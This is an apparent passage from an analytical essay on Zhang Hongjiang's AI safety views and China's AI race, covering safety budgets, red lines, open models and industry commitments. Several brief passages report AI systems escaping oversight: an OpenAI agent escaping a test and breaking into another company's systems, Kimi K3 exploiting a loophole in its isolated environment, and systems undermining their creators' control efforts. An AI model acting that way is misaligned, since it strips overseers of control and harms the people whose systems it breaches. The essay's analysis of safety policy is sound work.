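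The setting adds to the speech's significance. Hannas and colleagues read the State Council's 2017 plan as counting on self-improving AI to give China a growing lead. Zhang told an audience at a State Council forum that self-improvement could be catastrophic, and that avoiding catastrophe would take red lines, better governance, more safety technology and international cooperation. He also described large models as the start of a fourth technological revolution that would create one new industry after another, and he did not ask anyone to slow down.

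### The nuclear budget argument

The same month, Zhang gave a figure for his request at a Beijing panel that Bit Wise translated. He said he had heard at a closed-door meeting on AI that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes to safety. If so, he asked, shouldn't 10% or 15% go to safety in AI, given that it might also lead to human extinction?

The comparison looks different when the shares are written as ratios of safety research to everything else.

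| | Safety share | Safety to all other research |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear figure that Zhang heard | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| Beijing statement | At least one third | At least 1 to 2 |
| Zhang's higher figure | 15% | About 1 to 6 |
| Zhang's lower figure | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Zhang was asking for a ratio more than a hundred times lower than the one in his analogy, and less than half of what he had signed up to in the Beijing statement that month. He may have picked a number that developers would find hard to refuse.

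The 95% figure is shaky. Zhang said he believed it was correct, but he didn't name the speaker or a study. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Research on a reactor's cooling system keeps the plant running and prevents a meltdown, so an accountant could record all of it as either operations or safety. Similarly, training an AI model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. A developer who shared Zhang's 2023 view that smarter models can make things safer might reach 15% by relabelling work it was already doing.

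Another difference is that engineers have known for decades how to get power from a reactor, so it makes sense for most new reactor research to go into safety. AI developers are still working out how to build AGI. The analogy supports spending more on safety than a young industry would choose to, but it does not justify a specific share, such as 10% or 15%.

Setting safety spending as a share of the budget suits someone who wants both safety and a place at the frontier, because it sets no ceiling on capability research. A laboratory can spend as much as it likes on larger models if its safety spending grows in proportion. But with a fixed budget, a developer that goes from spending nothing on safety to spending 15% has 15% less for catching up, and under the Beijing formula it would have a third less. It loses no ground if its competitors do the same, but otherwise it falls further behind,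 which is a good reason for Zhang to want the obligation to be international.

On the same panel, Zhang said that any AI model released in future should have to pass a safety certification. He supported open source during the exploratory stage of research, partly because outsiders can check an open model more easily. That is true, but the certification would have to come before the release, because nobody can undo an open release.

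### The later statements

On 27 June 2024, the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) presented him as one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards, who considered international collaboration key. The headline quoted him as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". This is much stricter than the red line he had signed in March, which covers only consistent deception of designers and regulators about the other red lines. Taken literally, it would rule out most existing chatbots, since a model that can write a convincing villain can presumably also mislead somebody, but it is easier to defend as a principle for oversight.

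In Venice in September, Zhang and the other signatories proposed a way to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those agreed in Beijing. An international body could later set standards for verifying that each state was enforcing this requirement. The signatories also wanted emergency preparedness agreements between countries and research into ways of checking safety claims. Altman had asked for verifiable trust in 2023 without explaining how to get it. The Venice text at least divides the work between states. Each state inspects its own laboratories and other states need only check the inspection, though they would still have to trust what they were shown.

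By July 2025 the signatories in Shanghai thought that AI deception was already occurring, and wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS describes their remedy as verifiable global red lines for actions that AI must never take, together with safety evaluations before and after release, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Moving the red lines from abilities to actions makes some violations easier to establish, since an inspector can look for a record of what a system did, but the evidence may come after the harm.

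The London dialogue in April 2026 dealt mainly with people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the full statement. The signatories expect groups and individuals with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they consider some damage likely even if governments act urgently. They ask governments to coordinate, particularly the United States and China. They do not think voluntary commitments are enough, so they want a legal compact with capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release. For open-weight models, which Chinese developers had been releasing since before the first dialogue, they recommend filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data, though they admit this would only slow the spread of such knowledge.

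The London signatories also compared AI with nuclear power, and their comparison is stronger than Zhang's. They wrote that the Chernobyl disaster "decimated the global nuclear industry" and still counts against reactors that are vastly safer. An AI catastrophe could likewise destroy public trust and, with it, most of the technology's benefits. That argument doesn't depend on a figure for research budgets, and it gives an investor in AI companies a commercial reason to pay for safety.

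## Safety and catching up, 2024 to 2026

At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang asked for 10% or 15% of AI research spending to go to safety, but he spent far more time on how China should compete. His main opponent was Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who had signed the red lines with him that month.

### The dispute with Li Hang

Li accepted that OpenAI was a step ahead on AGI and said that Chinese companies and universities had to work harder to narrow the gap. But he thought China could do well without leading at the frontier. Chinese firms had been very good at applications in the internet era, and many applications do not need a model as large as GPT-4. He argued that if GPT-4 and a small model both score 90 points on a narrow task, the small one may have the advantage because it is cheaper.

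Zhang replied that this time might be different, because developers were now pursuing generality. A company with a specialised model that scored 70 points would always have to fear a general model that scored 90 and could do the same job. He said that all kinds of translation software had died after ChatGPT came out. Li pointed out that some American companies had found GPT-4 expensive and not very successful for specialised work. In Bit Wise's translation, Zhang answered that GPT-4 hadn't reached 90 points yet. This answer is a little too convenient, since it lets him treat every failure of a general model as temporary.

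Later evidence partly supports both men. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates talks from a summit in Beijing that January. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that phone makers had found a 7-billion-parameter model too big and a 1.8-billion-parameter model too small, and had asked for one in between. This is the kind of niche Li had in mind. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was closer to Zhang's view. He thought Chinese teams quickly mastered methods others had proved, and that "whether we can lead a new paradigm may be the core issue".

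Zhang had warned in 2024 against assuming that China would catch up with a new technology just because it had caught up in applications before. He noted that nine Chinese institutions ranked above MIT for AI papers in Stanford University's AI Index. He wanted China to turn quantity into quality and "move from follower status to breakthroughs and leadership", a more ambitious goal than Li's.

That goal is hard to reconcile with Zhang's fear of AGI. A small model that runs on a phone is very unlikely to improve itself or deceive a regulator. Li's strategy would have led Chinese companies to build fewer of the systems that worried Zhang.

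### Scaling and the computing gap

Zhang's ambition follows from his faith in scaling laws. When the moderator mentioned LeCun's doubts about large models, Zhang said people who expected this route to hit its limits soon "are actually not real practitioners". When an audience member asked about Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion on semiconductors, Zhang called the figure a reasonable prediction from scaling laws and said making current models a thousand times larger might require that much.

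If models keep improving with computing power, a country that has much less of it will struggle to keep up. The panel was not very worried about this. Li considered the bottleneck relatively short-term, and Zhang saw talent as the next thing to work on. In September 2025, Zhang devoted his speech at the Bund Summit in Shanghai to the computing gap between the United States and China. He was still speaking about safety as well. The day before, he gave a talk at Fudan University that covered AI agents and the potential risks of AGI, according to *Roundtable on "The Development and Challenges of Large Model Technologies"* (Li, 2025).

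Lin estimated that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said that American developers put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers. Zhang's request for safety spending is therefore harder to grant in China, where a laboratory that has committed most of its chips to customers would have to take the 15% from the little it has left for catching up.

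Zhang is correspondingly enthusiastic about building more infrastructure. In late 2025 he denied that AI infrastructure was in a bubble, and he repeated this in the Chinese text of his Yicai interview in September 2026. By then the spending was threatening the cash flow of large technology companies. He said that investment in AI data centres was no larger a share of GDP than railway construction had been in the nineteenth century. The comparison is an odd source of reassurance, because although railways transformed whole economies, many of the people who financed them lost their money when companies built too many lines too early. Zhang did accept that particular companies might be in a bubble.

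Zhang is a partner in an investment firm that has backed Li's employer, so he has an obvious reason to say that the boom is sound. His warnings about extinction are better evidence of what he thinks.

### The September 2026 interview

Zhang told Yicai during a forum in Singapore that AI may have crossed some red lines, citing a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. A heading in the Chinese text omits the "may". Zhang did not specify the lines, though the ones on power seeking and cyberattacks are plausible candidates. He said the incident was important for reasons other than the amount of harm.

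It worried him that nobody had designed the model to do harm. He found this more frightening than misuse by bad actors or systems built with malicious intent. In Yicai Global's translation, he said such a model "has the ability to design its own behaviors without realizing the risks involved". This is close to the problem Russell describes with fixed objectives.

Zhang told WIRED in 2023 that smarter models can make things safer. But in 2026 he was alarmed that a general model without special training could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He called an AI system with an IQ above 140 and a powerful knowledge base "a frightening prospect".

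Zhang wanted developers to immediately start putting more effort into testing models than into extending what they can do. This demanded more than the share of the budget he had asked for in 2024. He did not say what a developer should do if its tests fell behind.

He did not expect any country or company to restrain itself. He accepted that if one country stops, another will catch up, and concluded that AI needed coordination and supervision across borders. He thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control for two reasons. Satellites and seismometers can detect nuclear tests, whereas an AI model is software. And a limited number of state institutions carry out nuclear tests, whereas many companies develop frontier models and compete for profit and market position.

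The first of these reasons is only partly right. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would still need access to the building or its records.

### Open models, from 2024 to 2026

On the 2024 panel, Zhang said that open models were easier to verify and review. In 2026 he said that open-weight models were easier to fine-tune and therefore at greater risk of misuse than closed ones. The two statements are compatible, because anyone who has a model's parameters can both examine and alter them, but his emphasis has moved from review to misuse.

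The later view also complicates the safety certificate he proposed in 2024, because someone could download a certified model and train its safeguards away. A useful certificate for an open model would have to cover what the model can do after someone has tried hard to remove those safeguards.

Chinese developers have much to lose from limits on open release. On the panel, Li Hang endorsed a theory from Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, that the best company will not open its models, while the third and fourth might do so to gain an advantage. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave a more principled reason for openness in an internal memo, arguing that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

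Tang's argument works for flaws that outsiders can find and a developer can fix in the next version. It mostly doesn't work for a model that is already good at helping attackers, because they can keep the old version. Popa notes that at about the same time, Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models.

### What Chinese developers said about the race

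At the January 2026 summit, Tang said that open releases might make people think Chinese models had surpassed American ones, but that "our gap might still be widening" because the leading American models were mostly closed. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, whose views on scaling Zhang had praised in 2024, spoke at the same event. Quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, he said that people could not let fear stop progress.

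Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews, but a transcript of his meeting with investors in May 2026 leaked that July. An institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript to Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026), who reported on it in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. But the Chinese outlet Huxiu warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

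Liang called restraint DeepSeek's core strategy and said that greater restraint made success more likely. He meant that the company would forgo some products and profits to concentrate on AGI. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. According to an account on Phoenix Finance, he wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three.

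Liang plans to move from agents to continual learning, after which a model would be able to develop its own next version. The red line on autonomous improvement requires human approval and help for this. DeepSeek's staff could provide both, but Liang also said that the company would open-source its strongest models, and then whoever downloaded them would decide whether to approve.

The clearest argument for accelerating came from Eric Xu (徐直军), Huawei's rotating chairman, on 17 September 2026, a week before Zhang's forum in Singapore. Five days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a coordinated slowdown. Xu said that because American developers had far more computing power, they might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he suggested that Chinese companies may need to speed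 up until they "could also feel the risks from AI development". He also wanted a balance between development and risk, and in the fuller answer in IT之家's *华为徐直军回应"美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发"* (2026), he added that people must at least ensure AI does good rather than evil.

Xu has a point, since some failures probably appear only in very capable systems, and developers can't easily study a failure that their own models never show. But his advice reverses Zhang's order, in which testing comes first. Developers who followed it would also be waiting for a danger they can already read about. Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, would benefit from faster development, although Xu said it already could not make enough to meet demand.

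Chinese developers may not take long to match OpenAI's July agent. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A US government assessment by CAISI (2026) is consistent with that estimate. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released that month, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. On Sacks's figures, Chinese developers would have something like the July agent between January and April 2027, or between July 2027 and January 2028 on Liang's longer estimate. These dates are rough because outsiders cannot compare the models that laboratories are testing.

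Chinese systems already show signs of trouble. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an American security firm's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a test. Thorbecke also quotes a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, that calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy".

Zhang talked about AI doom at a State Council forum two and a half years before Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that nobody in China does. Chinese company founders seldom discuss it. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that they leave the largest questions about AI to the state because they have seen what happens to executives who appear too independent. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they are unworried.

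### Commitments and published tests

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow outside oversight and support research on frontier AI safety. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, calls this the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken. A state-affiliated think tank asked the companies to report on implementation by March 2025.

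However, the commitments are voluntary, and they put less emphasis on defining unacceptable levels of risk than the commitments that companies from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024. A Chinese developer could keep every promise on the list without stating when it would hold back a model.

Concordia AI has since found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results alongside any model release over the past year, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The figure apparently comes from Concordia's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which the group's newsletter page lists among its July publications. This was a low bar, since publishing results with a single release was enough to count. However, a company that published no results may still have tested its models privately.

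Chinese industry insiders said in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) that Chinese companies manage risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. That argument is reasonable for questions such as which answers might offend users, but it is a weaker reason not to publish tests for cyberattack skills, which are equally dangerous in any country. American companies have weaknesses here too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and others sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

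### The suspicion that safety means containment

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China. Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

There is some basis for the suspicion. The United States justified its chip export restrictions on national security grounds, and Wang notes that Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian regimes. A Chinese official who hears Anthropic's head call for a slowdown can fairly ask who would be ahead at the end of it.

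A halt at a fixed level of AI capability, like the pause proposed in 2023, restricts those who are behind very little. If everyone must instead limit the growth of their computing power by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead. China would have good reason to reject a proportional limit and much less reason to reject a halt.

Zhang's reply in the Yicai interview was more sweeping. He called zero-sum thinking about AI short-sighted and said that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". This will persuade people who already believe survival is at stake, but it gives a sceptical official no reason to think the danger is real, or that the Americans would keep their side of a bargain that Zhang himself considers hard to verify.

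At Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. A government that wants to move fast can accept this argument more easily than Zhang's, which would sometimes require China to give something up. But Ding's argument supports safety work only insofar as that work makes acceleration possible.

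Not all official opinion is dismissive. In September 2026 China released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is a start on the cross-border mechanism Zhang wants, but it would be used only after something had gone wrong.

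### BAAI and the resources for safety

Zhang promised in 2023 that BAAI would put more effort into alignment. Critics have since complained that it produces little safety research, and the available evidence mostly supports them. Concordia AI's newsletter listed seven noteworthy technical papers on safety from the first quarter of 2025 and linked none of them to BAAI. They came mainly from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab, another state-backed institute. Shanghai AI Lab also ran the tests for deception and other frontier risks that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* discusses. The newsletter's sample is small and hand-picked, but the lack of any paper linked to BAAI is a poor result for an institute that had made alignment a public priority.

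BAAI has a better record as an organiser. It co-hosted the dialogue that produced the red lines, and in February 2025 it became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers calls the association an all-star team with limited resources.

Chinese AI safety research has grown. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months to spring 2024. Thorbecke, citing Concordia, reports that monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Zhang may have contributed to this growth, but so did the spread of AI agents and the Communist Party leadership's decision in July 2024 to link AI safety with national security.

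The number of papers is also a poor guide to the share of spending that goes to safety, which Zhang asked developers to change. If investment in AI grew by more than 60% over the same period, that share could have fallen even as the number of papers grew. In September 2026, Zhang judged that funding for safety research worldwide was still far from adequate.
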